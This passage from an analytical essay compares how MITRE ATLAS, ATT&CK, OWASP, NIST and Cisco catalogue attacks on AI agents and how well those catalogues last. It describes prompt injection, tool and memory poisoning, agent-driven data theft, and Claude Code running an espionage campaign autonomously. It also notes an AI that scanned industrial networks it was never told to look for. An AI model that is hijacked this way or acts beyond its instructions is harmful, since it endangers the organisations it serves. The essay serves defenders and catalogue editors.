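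AI Agent Tool Poisoning is only partly new. Attackers have long hidden code in trusted programs, but with an agent they can also change just the description of a tool. In ordinary software, a description is for people to read, and altering it doesn't affect what the program does. An agent's model reads the description when deciding how to use the tool, so a false one can change the agent's behaviour while the tool's code stays the same.

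OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation entry is a similar mixture of old and new. Fraudsters have always tried to get false payments approved. In Sotiropoulos's example, though, a poisoned memory leads the company's own assistant to tell a finance employee that it has checked a supplier, and the employee never deals with the fraudster.

### Names that may age

Names that copy the industry's current vocabulary, such as RAG Credential Harvesting, are the most likely to go out of date. Mend.io mentions a separate OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10, and "skill" is a current word for what an earlier product called a plugin. According to Cycode, there is also an OWASP MCP Top 10. If developers replaced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the title of that whole list would be obsolete, even though agents would still have to decide which outside tools to trust.

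Other entries mention products or protocols only in their definitions. AI Agent Tool Poisoning refers to MCP connections, and Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool gives OpenClaw's registry as an example. MITRE could replace either reference without renaming the technique, so these entries should be easier to maintain. Such details change quickly. The registry is called "ClawdHub" in MITRE's February report, "OpenClaw Hub" in the ATLAS definition and "ClawHub" in OpenClaw's documentation.

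The term "AI agent" appears in many of the names. It is much broader than "plugin" and will probably last longer, but these entries would all need review if the industry adopted another word.

### The companies that write the entries

Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them. It also advises security leaders to consider whether vendors link their detections to ATLAS techniques, and calls this alignment a sign of capability that buyers look for. Zenity helps write those techniques, which gives it an advantage in that comparison.

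Zenity also has knowledge that MITRE would find hard to get alone. Its researchers study how people misconfigure and manipulate agents, and have presented the results at conferences such as Black Hat. An independent academic might have less commercial interest but would rarely see as many companies' agents in use. Some of the evidence is also public, such as the research on which Zenity based its case study of SesameOp, the backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's service.

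The commercial interest seems more likely to affect how contributors present an attack than whether they tell the truth about it working. A false claim would be embarrassing once somebody tried to reproduce the attack, whereas calling it new is safer and helps to sell a new kind of product. By the sorting above, only 3 of the 23 entries support the claim of novelty.

Besides sellers, the contributors to MITRE's Secure AI project include banks, a hospital group and a telecommunications company, which have to defend AI systems and gain little from a longer list of threats. They could press anyone who proposes a technique to identify the closest older one, as ATT&CK's submissions page already requires.

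Agreement between the catalogues may not be independent confirmation. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, both sat on the 11-member expert review board for OWASP's agentic list. Their experience probably improved the list, but when ATLAS, OWASP and NIST all include poisoned memory or hijacked tools, some of the same people may have recommended the entry each time.

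## How fast MITRE's original catalogue changes, and its new AI techniques

MITRE gave prompt injection its own entries in ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, almost three years after it announced the ATLAS entries on language models. MITRE has generally expanded ATT&CK more slowly than ATLAS. ATT&CK's longer record gives some idea of how much revision is normal for a catalogue of attacks.

### Growth since 2021

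Between October 2021 and October 2026, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew from 188 techniques to 227 (about 21%) and from 379 sub-techniques to 479 (about 26%). The number of techniques in ATLAS more than tripled over roughly the same period.

The percentages exaggerate the difference because ATLAS started with only 30 techniques. ATT&CK gained 139 techniques and sub-techniques, and ATLAS gained about 123. But sub-techniques made up 72% of the gain in ATT&CK and only about 42% of the gain in ATLAS. ATT&CK's editors apparently add new behaviours under existing techniques more often than ATLAS's do, as one would hope if ATT&CK's techniques describe lasting behaviour.

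ATT&CK was also eight years old in 2021, when ATLAS had just opened, and it had grown quickly in its early years. About seven years after MITRE wrote the first version, it had 266 techniques, an average of up to 38 a year. ATLAS reached about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in less than six years, or about 30 a year. That rate seems fairly ordinary for a young catalogue, so it is not good evidence that attacks on AI change faster than other attacks.

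Even ATT&CK's slower growth may overstate how much intruders change. In a talk at MITRE's conference on the catalogue, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that intruders have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years. According to his abstract in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, new technologies and uneven visibility create an illusion of change. Uneven visibility could also hide real change, since a security company will keep seeing the techniques it already knows how to detect. Still, his claim is consistent with ATT&CK growing mainly by adding detail.

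### Changes of structure

MITRE has reorganised ATT&CK several times, and the counts can move a long way when it does.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Main change of structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2020 | 12 | 266 | None | – |
| July 2020 (v7) | 12 | 156 | 272 | Sub-techniques introduced |
| October 2020 (v8) | 14 | 177 | 348 | Two tactics replaced PRE-ATT&CK |
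| October 2021 (v10) | 14 | 188 | 379 | – |
| April 2026 (v19) | 15 | 222 | 475 | Defense Evasion split in two |
| October 2026 (v20) | 15 | 227 | 479 | – |

In July 2020 the number of techniques in the original catalogue fell by 110 because MITRE introduced sub-techniques and moved many old techniques down a level or merged them (MITRE, 2020). ATLAS has had sub-techniques since it launched, so it will probably never need a reorganisation on that scale. But its editors could one day group its three techniques for finding passwords through AI agents in the same way.

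PRE-ATT&CK was a separate catalogue of what intruders do before they break in, such as researching a target. In October 2020, MITRE replaced it with two new tactics in ATT&CK, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which ATLAS inherited.

Product names have caused trouble in ATT&CK too. Each entry lists the platforms it applies to, and until 2024 these included Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace. In version 16 MITRE replaced them with Identity Provider and Office Suite, much the same correction as renaming LLM Plugin Compromise in ATLAS. ATT&CK was already more than ten years old at that point, so experience evidently doesn't stop editors from using current names.

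### The end of Defense Evasion

Defense Evasion was ATT&CK's tactic for getting past a company's defences, and by 2026 it contained more than 40 techniques. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*, an Italian trade article, quotes MITRE's reasons for splitting it, which are that hiding from defences and breaking them are different behaviours, and that defenders cannot set priorities clearly if one category contains both.

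If an intruder gives a malicious program the name of a Windows component, the antivirus software may keep running but detect nothing, so the defender has to notice that an apparently normal program is behaving oddly. If the intruder switches the antivirus off instead, an alert that it has stopped reporting may be enough to reveal the intrusion.

Version 19 puts disguising the program under a tactic called Stealth and switching off the antivirus under one called Defense Impairment. MITRE defines the aim of Defense Impairment as breaking security mechanisms so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams, lists 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment as of version 20.

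Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) described some techniques as appearing under both tactics. None do in Rees's copy of version 20. MITRE seems to have split at least one ambiguous technique in two, since there are now separate entries called Exploitation for Stealth and Exploitation for Defense Impairment.

MITRE also broke up a large technique called Impair Defenses. One of its sub-techniques, Safe Mode Boot, is now a technique of its own. It involves restarting a computer in a mode where much of its security software doesn't run. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists an entry on disabling the Windows event log among the additions in version 19, but the entry's references include a 2021 test of the same behaviour under its old number, T1562.002. Counting additions as new attacks would therefore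 wrongly include this one.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) points out that no adversary changed their behaviour on the day of the split. Defenders still had work to do, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how the security company's customers can find their affected rules and assign them to the new categories. Stealth also kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005. An old record with that number may now seem to be about hiding when the intruder had disabled something, so this identifier is only safe to use with a version number.

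In July 2026, ATLAS still had a tactic called Defense Evasion, defined as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. This is closer to ATT&CK's Stealth tactic than to its Defense Impairment tactic, so MITRE's two catalogues now have different names for closely related aims.

Tactics ought to be the most stable level, and the intruders' aims had not changed. Intruders had been hiding from security tools and disabling them for as long as ATT&CK had existed. The editors made the split because they had changed their view of which aims defenders needed to tell apart.

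### A technique that came back

MITRE revokes an entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry when it retires it without a replacement. In April 2026 MITRE revoked nine techniques in the separate ATT&CK matrix for industrial control systems, mostly because it was introducing sub-techniques there. Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, for example, became sub-techniques of Insecure Credentials, so both attacks remain in the catalogue.

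MITRE can reverse a deprecation. In October 2026 it restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a technique in the matrix for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022. The entry covers getting a harmful app onto a phone without going through the official app store, and attackers had kept doing this while the entry was out of the matrix.

The release notes don't give a reason for the return. They list 78 mobile techniques, one more than in version 19, but no new ones, so the restored entry seems to account for the increase.

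### The AI entries in versions 19 and 20

ATT&CK already had an entry for obtaining AI tools. Most of version 19's AI additions also covered attackers who use AI, while version 20 added attacks on AI systems. The lower-case names in this table are descriptions.

| Entry | Version | What the intruder does | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | Asks a chatbot about possible targets | The intruder's tool |
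| Generate Content | 19 | Makes text, audio, images or video to deceive people | An optional tool |
| hiding content in invisible characters | 19 | Conceals code, or instructions meant for a model | Sometimes the target |
| Direct Prompt Injection | 20 | Gives a model instructions as its user | The target |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 20 | Plants instructions in content a model reads | The target |
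| data theft through AI agents | 20 | Gets information out by way of an agent | The target, and the way out |

The definition of Generate Content, for example, should last even if forgers change tools. It covers material that the intruder makes by hand, buys from someone else or produces with AI, because a fake letter or voice has to convince the victim however it was made.

Query Public AI Services may not last as long. An intruder uses this technique to find out who works at a company or what software it uses, but could learn the same from an ordinary web search, which is already a separate technique. The reason given in the changelog for adding it is the scale at which an AI service can collect and combine public information. But search engines increasingly answer questions with AI too, so it could become hard to say which technique an intruder used, and a defender would rarely see either.

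Rees's site flags nine additions for version 20, which matches the rise of five techniques and four sub-techniques in MITRE's counts. Both forms of prompt injection are in the column for Execution, which covers ways to run the attacker's code. A sentence in an email can act as a command if an agent follows it, even though it is not code in the usual sense. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news article, is the source of the report on data theft through agents. It also mentions a technique for stealing the passwords that some apps use in place of a second log-in check.

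SQL injection never got its own technique because it needs no separate defences. Prompt injection may have two techniques because software patches and checks on web forms won't reliably stop it, and because its direct and indirect forms need different defences. A company can limit who uses its agent but has much less control over who sends the agent email.

If the editors followed ATT&CK's submission rules, the additions also suggest that someone has used each form of prompt injection in a real attack. This is consistent with OWASP finding few recorded incidents, because a technique can qualify for ATT&CK and still be rare.

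### How MITRE divides AI attacks between its catalogues

ATLAS and ATT&CK are only partly divided by whether the target is an AI system. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says ATLAS exists because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some attack paths that AI introduces. That reasoning would put attacks on AI systems in ATLAS and all other attacks in ATT&CK. But ATLAS includes SesameOp, in which the AI service only carried the attackers' messages, and ATT&CK now includes attacks whose target is a model.

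MITRE describes the new techniques in version 20 as "AI-focused and AI-enabled", presumably meaning attacks on AI and attacks that use it. ATT&CK now includes both kinds, so whether an attack involves AI no longer determines which catalogue it belongs to.

ATT&CK's stricter standard of evidence may better explain the boundary between the two catalogues. An attack on AI could start in ATLAS and enter ATT&CK once it turns up in ordinary intrusions. Theft through an agent's tools fits this pattern, since Zenity helped MITRE add a technique for it to ATLAS in September 2025 and a similar one reached ATT&CK 13 months later. Data poisoning doesn't fit as well. ATLAS labels it "realized", which should make it eligible, but it is missing from both the new entries in Rees's matrix and the Japanese report. Perhaps ATT&CK's editors also consider whether a team defending a company network is likely to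 meet the attack.

Because of the overlap, a monitoring team that already labels its alerts with ATT&CK techniques can now record an injected email without learning a second catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also plans to add its code for imitating prompt injection to Caldera, MITRE's software for rehearsing intrusions. But the overlap also means that one incident can have two sets of identifiers, and a company that adds up its coverage of both catalogues would count the same defence twice.

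The overlap also modestly supports the idea that prompt injection is a lasting entry. The editors of the slower and stricter catalogue chose to include it three years and several generations of models after ATLAS did. They work for the same organisation as the editors of ATLAS, so their choice is hardly independent.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares ATT&CK with what attackers ask an AI to do. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The people behind these accounts used Claude to prepare or carry out attacks on ordinary computer systems, so the study offers almost no evidence on the attacks on AI systems that ATLAS catalogues.

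Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts in that period, but the researchers included only those for which they had enough detail to identify ATT&CK techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the behaviours described in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, and every tactic appeared at least once.

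Most of the activity was preparation. About 560 accounts, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement within a network. The median account used 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

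Skill made little difference to the number of techniques attackers used. According to IT-Online, which reprinted Anthropic's summary, the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Using many techniques once suggested an experienced team, but it may now suggest only that the attacker has a capable model.

The study came out on 3 June 2026, five weeks after version 19 changed the categories it used. Its most common tactic, found in 84% of accounts, was Defense Evasion, which MITRE had just split. MITRE had also broken up Impair Defenses, a technique that 55% of accounts had used. The observations are still valid, but anyone comparing them with a later study will first have to match the old labels to the new ones.

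### Missing techniques and missing measures

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. All 13,873 observations fitted existing entries, but this is weaker evidence of full coverage than it looks, because the researchers selected accounts they could map and their method turned summaries into ATT&CK techniques. A behaviour with no entry could easily have dropped out before anyone counted it.

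Their best example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. The attackers connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands, to ordinary tools for testing network security. The model explored networks, exploited flaws, stole credentials and chose what to do next, and people intervened only at a few important moments. The campaign scored 100, but it used 30 techniques under 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores.

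Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK has no identifier for an AI that runs a whole attack, changes direction as it goes or acts without human approval. This is true, but it doesn't mean that techniques are missing. Stealing a password is the same behaviour whether a person or a model chose to do it, and ATT&CK has no technique for a human team leader who decides what to do next, either.

The catalogue has no way to record how much of an attack the AI ran or how fast it went. If a human team spent three weeks on one company, and an agent using the same eight techniques got through 30 companies in an afternoon, the two intrusions would look identical on the ATT&CK matrix, although the agent's targets would have far less time to respond. Adding a technique called something like "autonomous attack" would only partly fix this, because it would not distinguish an attack that took an afternoon from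 one that took a week. Victims also often couldn't tell whether the technique applied.

The researchers propose that ATT&CK add categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker links techniques together. Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE in June, but the release notes for version 20 list no such category.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the difference in similar terms on 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous incidents involving software that uses language models to automate attacks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports the agency as saying that these programs let attackers work faster and against more organisations, without changing their tactics, techniques and procedures or the flaws they target. CISA did not say how many incidents it had seen,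 but its view is useful because it came from helping victims, whereas Anthropic could observe only the attackers' side.

Some techniques were probably also missing. Version 18 had no separate entry for researching a target with a chatbot, so the study would have had to record that under something else. MITRE added an entry in version 19. ATT&CK may also lack a way to record what a model does without being asked. Version 20 includes a campaign against the Mexican government, presumably the one described in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by the industrial security company Dragos. Dragos reports that attackers used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a water utility. The AI identified a neighbouring network of industrial equipment although nobody had told it to look for one. ATT&CK can record that somebody discovered the network,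 but not that the model did so unprompted.

If MITRE adds measures of speed and autonomy, they would fit better in the records of individual campaigns than in the definitions of techniques. The time an attack takes will change with every new model, so a definition that included it would soon be out of date. A campaign record has a date, so it can stay accurate after attackers become faster.

CISA's advice to defenders was also mostly familiar. It recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, fixing serious flaws quickly and using log-in methods that resist phishing. These measures all hinder the same techniques when people carry them out. CISA also told organisations to watch for unusual bursts of activity and to decide in advance who may act to contain an attack. That preparation matters more when an attack is fast, and an Elastic executive told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen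 credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

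## Whether newly published attacks fit the existing entries

Guru and colleagues could fit all their observations into ATT&CK partly because they studied only accounts they could map. A fairer test would start with attacks published after a catalogue's release, whether or not they seem to fit, and count how many the old entries describe.

### A test with a frozen catalogue

Suppose a researcher takes ATLAS as it stood in September 2025 and collects the attacks published over the following year. An analyst then looks for the entry that best describes each attack and records an exact fit, a loose fit or no fit.

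An attack fits an entry exactly if the definition already describes it, and loosely if the analyst has to stretch the definition. Indirect prompt injection, for example, exactly fits an attack that hides instructions in a web page to make an agent send out files. Until July 2026, Manipulate AI Model loosely fit an attack that altered the templates used to assemble a model's prompts; MITRE then broadened the entry to mention this. Before February 2026, an agent's escape from its container would probably have been a miss, because ATLAS had no Escape to Host technique.

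A new attack that matches no entry shows that the catalogue has a gap, but not that its existing entries have expired. To find expired entries, a researcher would also have to count the ones that no new attack matched. Some of those might describe attacks that still work but that researchers have stopped studying.

New attacks may fit a catalogue's entries only because the entries are vague. One safeguard is to call a fit exact only if the defences listed for the entry would also work against the new attack.

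The test also needs a comparison group, because some attacks would have fitted badly even on the day of the freeze. The researcher could mix in attacks from the year before the freeze and remove the dates. If 70% of the older attacks and 60% of the newer ones fitted exactly, only the ten-point difference could be a sign of ageing.

Several groups have compared attacks with catalogues, but none of the studies discussed here fixed a version of a catalogue and then collected attacks published after it. Other studies may have done this.

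### Studies that looked for gaps

One research question in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) is which threats in the AI Incident Database, the research literature and machine-learning code repositories are missing from ATLAS. This is fairly close to testing whether newly published attacks fit the existing entries, but it treats an attack that MITRE overlooked in 2021 the same as one that nobody had thought of until 2025.

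*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, follows a more promising order. The researchers built categories from earlier surveys, then checked them against 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. But they settled on the final six categories only after this check, so they could adjust them to fit the papers. In a frozen test, they would have left the categories unchanged and recorded any misfits.

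The 2025 guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues gives actual counts. They matched 16 attacks and variants to ATLAS and found no counterpart for five of them:

- **Attribute inference**: the attacker works out an unknown detail about someone in the training data.
- **Property inference**: the attacker learns a general fact about the training data as a whole.
- **Prompt stealing**: the attacker reconstructs another person's prompt from the model's output.
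- **Adversarial fine-tuning**: the attacker trains a model further to remove its safety restrictions.
- **Rowhammer**: the attacker accesses one row of computer memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows.

The other 11 had counterparts, so ATLAS covered 69% of the list. Researchers had published the Rowhammer effect in 2014 and property inference soon afterwards, years before ATLAS opened, although Kiribuchi and colleagues describe their guide as adding "relatively recent findings". These two gaps, at least, come from what MITRE chose to include, so they provide little evidence of how its entries have aged.

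The 69% figure also depends on how strictly the entries are read. ATLAS has a general technique for extracting private information through a model's query interface, and attribute and property inference could both fall under it. Adversarial fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and Rowhammer can too, so both would fit loosely under Poison AI Model. On this generous reading, only prompt stealing fits no entry and coverage rises to 94%, so reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

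### Mappings for AI agents

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, March 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, mapped seven routes of attack to OWASP's 2025 LLM list and to ATLAS. It began with about 100 candidate sources, about 40 of which were read in full. Every route received at least one identifier from each catalogue, so all seven fit the existing entries if any match counts.

The survey, however, describes the mappings as "conceptual rather than one-to-one". OWASP's Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency entries are each matched to three of the seven routes. Attacks on an agent's memory have two close matches in ATLAS, the Memory and Thread sub-techniques, but no category of their own on the OWASP list. The nearest ATLAS entry for attacks between agents is indirect prompt injection. It describes one agent sending another a malicious instruction, but does not directly cover an attack that spreads through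 a whole network of agents.

MITRE had added Memory and Thread only six months earlier. If the survey had used the ATLAS release from before that update, the same memory attacks would have been loose fits at best. The score therefore partly measures how recently the editors worked on the topic.

Also in March, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of cooperating agents in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, their response to NIST's request for information on agent security. The threats were an AI model's proposals rather than published attacks. The model produced about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of agent systems, one professional with an NVIDIA certification in the subject reviewed them, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 main items.

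In one item, for example, an attacker hijacks keyboard shortcuts so that a person accidentally approves an agent's action. This could happen, but an editor might reasonably treat it as a detail of a broader technique. The prompts also required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, including in NIST's taxonomy. A list built this way should fit existing catalogues poorly, so the low scores are unsurprising.

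Nguyen and colleagues report that OWASP's agentic project had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but also that no framework covered a majority of any category. The two statements are easier to reconcile if 65.3% is an average score divided by the maximum. The reported averages suggest a scale from 1 to 3, on which 65.3% of the maximum is 1.96. Because a framework that covered no threats would still score 1, or 33%, a score of 1.96 is only about 48% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

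Even with a clearer scale, this review could not show whether entries last. It shows that the frameworks contain little about many of the threats an AI model generated, which is somewhat useful to an editor planning new entries, but nobody knows how many of the 193 threats attackers will ever use.

### Sorting attacks by mechanism

A catalogue that sorts attacks by causal mechanism, the process by which an attack influences an agent, might need less revision than a list of techniques. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agents of Chaos*. They screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks, all published by July 2026.

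An attack did not count as distinct if only its wording, victim model or goal was new. Instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a document could all count as the same attack, because each exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data. But one malicious file could contain two attacks if one needed the model to follow instructions in the text and the other needed the computer to run code.

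Each attack went into one of eight classes. The last column of the table lists words that may go out of date.

| Class | Attacks | Current terms in the name |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | – |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | MCP |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 | RAG |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | – |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | – |
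| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | Computer-use, coding-agent |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | Skills |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | – |

All 284 attacks fit because the researchers derived the classes from them, so the perfect score is not evidence of durability.

Truong-Le and colleagues' scheme records where the attacker inserts something, the event that activates it, the attacker's objective and several other details separately from the class, which should reduce revision. If attackers started hiding instructions in calendar invitations, the class would stay the same and only the insertion point might need a new value. In ATLAS, a new insertion point has often meant a new entry. Somebody would still have to maintain the scheme's lists of values, so it would remove only part of the work.

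The names are less promising because four of the eight, covering 179 attacks or 63% of the total, contain a term for something developers currently build. The classes are also not purely mechanisms. "Computer-use and coding-agent attacks" describes where an attack happens, and such an attack could easily begin with prompt injection. The researchers' rule for these cases is to choose the decisive mechanism, but analysts can disagree about which one was decisive.

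### Describing an attack with several labels

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and describes each threat along four dimensions instead of assigning it to one class. It writes a threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, P is the security property it violates, and A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it.

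If a malicious reply from a software tool tricks an agent into deleting a file, S is reasoning and planning, B is the boundary between agent and tool, and P is the integrity of the agent's actions and permissions. A is "single-agent" if researchers tried the attack only on an agent working alone. If one agent poisoned a memory that it shared with others, S would be memory and knowledge, B would be the boundary between agents, and P would be the integrity of stored knowledge.

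There are eight labels for S, seven for B and eight for P, which gives 8 × 7 × 8 = 448 combinations even if a threat takes only one label from each. The editors can therefore describe a new attack with a new combination of existing labels, without adding any. The labels are also fairly general. "Agent–Tool/Service" would still apply if MCP disappeared, just as it would have after the end of ChatGPT's plugins.

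This scheme would probably need fewer revisions to its basic labels than the other. It would pass a frozen-catalogue test almost automatically, because nearly any attack on an agent would affect some component and violate some property. The labels also don't record the order of events, so an investigator learns less from them than from an ATLAS case study.

Baek and colleagues still have to list named threats under the labels. These include tool poisoning and "rug pulls", in which a tool becomes malicious after gaining a user's trust. That list will need additions, much as ATLAS does. The fourth dimension will change even more often, because every new experiment can add an arrangement of agents to a threat's record.

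Its advantage is that it separates attacks people have described from those they have tested. Only 22 of the studies met the conditions for a closer look, which included a working attack and public code, data or prompts. Most of those experiments involved single agents, and there was less evidence on attacks that spread among several agents or develop over a long period. MITRE's maturity levels serve a similar purpose, but the ATLAS label "demonstrated" doesn't show whether the demonstration used one agent or several.

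### Cisco's case against waiting for evidence

In December 2025, the networking company Cisco published its own catalogue of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) call ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind, but criticise it for relying on documented attacks instead of "forward-looking scenarios" and for incomplete coverage of fast-changing threats. The gaps they name are harmful content, attacks that combine several kinds of media, and the coordination of agents.

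A company that installed agents in early 2025 could not have learned from ATLAS how attackers might poison the agents' memory, because MITRE had not yet added the entry. When MITRE waits for a public demonstration before adding an attack, the first victims get no warning from the catalogue.

On the other hand, defenders can reproduce a documented attack and test against it, whereas an imagined one may lead them to spend money on a problem that never arises. An AI model produced 1,700 threats for Nguyen and colleagues, so a catalogue that accepted any plausible threat could grow quickly. Requiring evidence first keeps out most of that speculation.

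ATLAS is also less strict than the criticism suggests. MITRE accepts attacks that have worked only in research, without waiting for a real intrusion. It published its OpenClaw cases within about two weeks of the earliest attack. ATLAS does lag behind new attacks, but sometimes only by days, and its editors could shorten the delay further without listing hypothetical attacks.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems and has an interest in the success of its framework. In a table comparing coverage in seven areas, Chang and colleagues gave their own framework a "Yes" in all seven. They gave ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists one "Yes" each. They gave ATLAS a "No" for "multi-agent/tools", but "Partial" would have been easier to defend, because MITRE had added entries on agents three months earlier, including one on stealing data through an agent's tools.

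The choice of areas also favours Cisco. One area is content safety, which is outside the scope of ATLAS. Of Cisco's 112 sub-techniques, 25 are kinds of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse. These may be worth monitoring, but they describe a model's output rather than attacks on it.

A forward-looking catalogue still needs revision. Chang and colleagues promise updates as new threats appear and theoretical ones become real. The report also calls AITech-1.3 Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text and Goal Manipulation in the appendix. The most likely reason is that Cisco reorganised the list while writing it. In line with the thinking behind ATT&CK, Cisco leaves procedures out of its taxonomy because they are too numerous and change too quickly to catalogue.

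A researcher could help settle the argument by mapping the attacks of 2026 onto Cisco's first release and the ATLAS release from November 2025, without updating either. If Cisco anticipated new attacks well, fewer of them should fall outside its framework than outside ATLAS. If it was mostly speculating, many of its entries should match none of the attacks.

### Whether two analysts choose the same entry

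All these comparisons assume that a second analyst would map the attacks in the same way. Researchers have measured this mostly for ATT&CK, by having two people label the same incident reports. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Before settling their differences, the two coders in the study by Truong-Le and colleagues chose the same class for 78.6% of the attacks that both had recorded. Their kappa was 0.75, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 14% of the attacks by chance.

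Results for ATT&CK are similar. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two authors labelled sentences from 83 incident reports. They reached an average kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, but fell short of their quality threshold of 0.7 on 49 of them. They also ignored sub-techniques, which made the task easier. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76 using written guidelines that addressed the usual causes of disagreement. The guidelines probably helped, though the two projects used different data.

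These figures leave out much of the disagreement, because an analyst first has to notice an attack and decide where it begins and ends. The next table compares the work of Truong-Le and colleagues with one report from *CTI-HAL* (2025), a set of labelled reports on hacking groups. The report describes a phishing campaign that it tentatively attributes to the group APT29.

| | Records by each person | Recorded by both | Same label | Share of those recorded by both | Share of all records |
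|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 280 and 251 | 164 | about 125 | 79% of the 159 with complete labels | 34% |
| *CTI-HAL*, one report | 22 and 19 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 27% |

The last column is somewhat too harsh, because one coder may have recorded as two attacks what the other recorded as one. Their identifiers would then not match even if they understood the source in the same way. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that their kappa does not measure agreement on which attacks exist. But a frozen-catalogue test would have the same problem, since its percentages depend on how many attacks are counted.

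Some disagreement between analysts comes from the catalogues themselves. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains that related techniques often use the same basic operations, so a single action can be ambiguous on its own. A program that opens a file of passwords might be stealing credentials or just collecting every file it finds. Similarly, when a malicious email makes an agent send out a document, one analyst could choose indirect prompt injection and another could choose exfiltration through the agent's tools, and each would be right about a different step of the attack. The instructions for a test should therefore let analysts choose several entries or tell them which step to classify.

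### What disagreement does to coverage

A coverage figure can change a great deal depending on whether researchers include disputed cases in the total. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used language models to check 20 collections of network traffic against 68 ATT&CK techniques. The models labelled each match direct, indirect or none, much like exact fits, loose fits and misses. Suppose the models in such a study disagreed on 12 of the 68 techniques. A collection that covered 28 of the others would have 41% coverage if the researchers kept the disputed techniques in the total, but 50% if they left them out.

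Counting loose fits can change coverage figures even more. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) links 333 ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS, but MITRE publishes links for only 33 of them. The study linked the other 300 by matching tactics with seemingly similar meanings, and it labels these links as its own inferences. Including them raises coverage from 10% to 100%.

A classification method can also hide every incident that fits no entry. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), an exploratory report that has not been peer reviewed, says the classifier used on OWASP's incidents could not label any of them "out of scope", although about 38% of the reference sample belonged in no category.

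Human analysts can answer "none of these", but they are expensive. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) considered it impractical to have several experts relabel the whole dataset, and used language models to judge the labels instead. For a frozen-catalogue test, a sensible compromise might be to have a model suggest entries and two people decide independently, at least for attacks that seem to fit badly.

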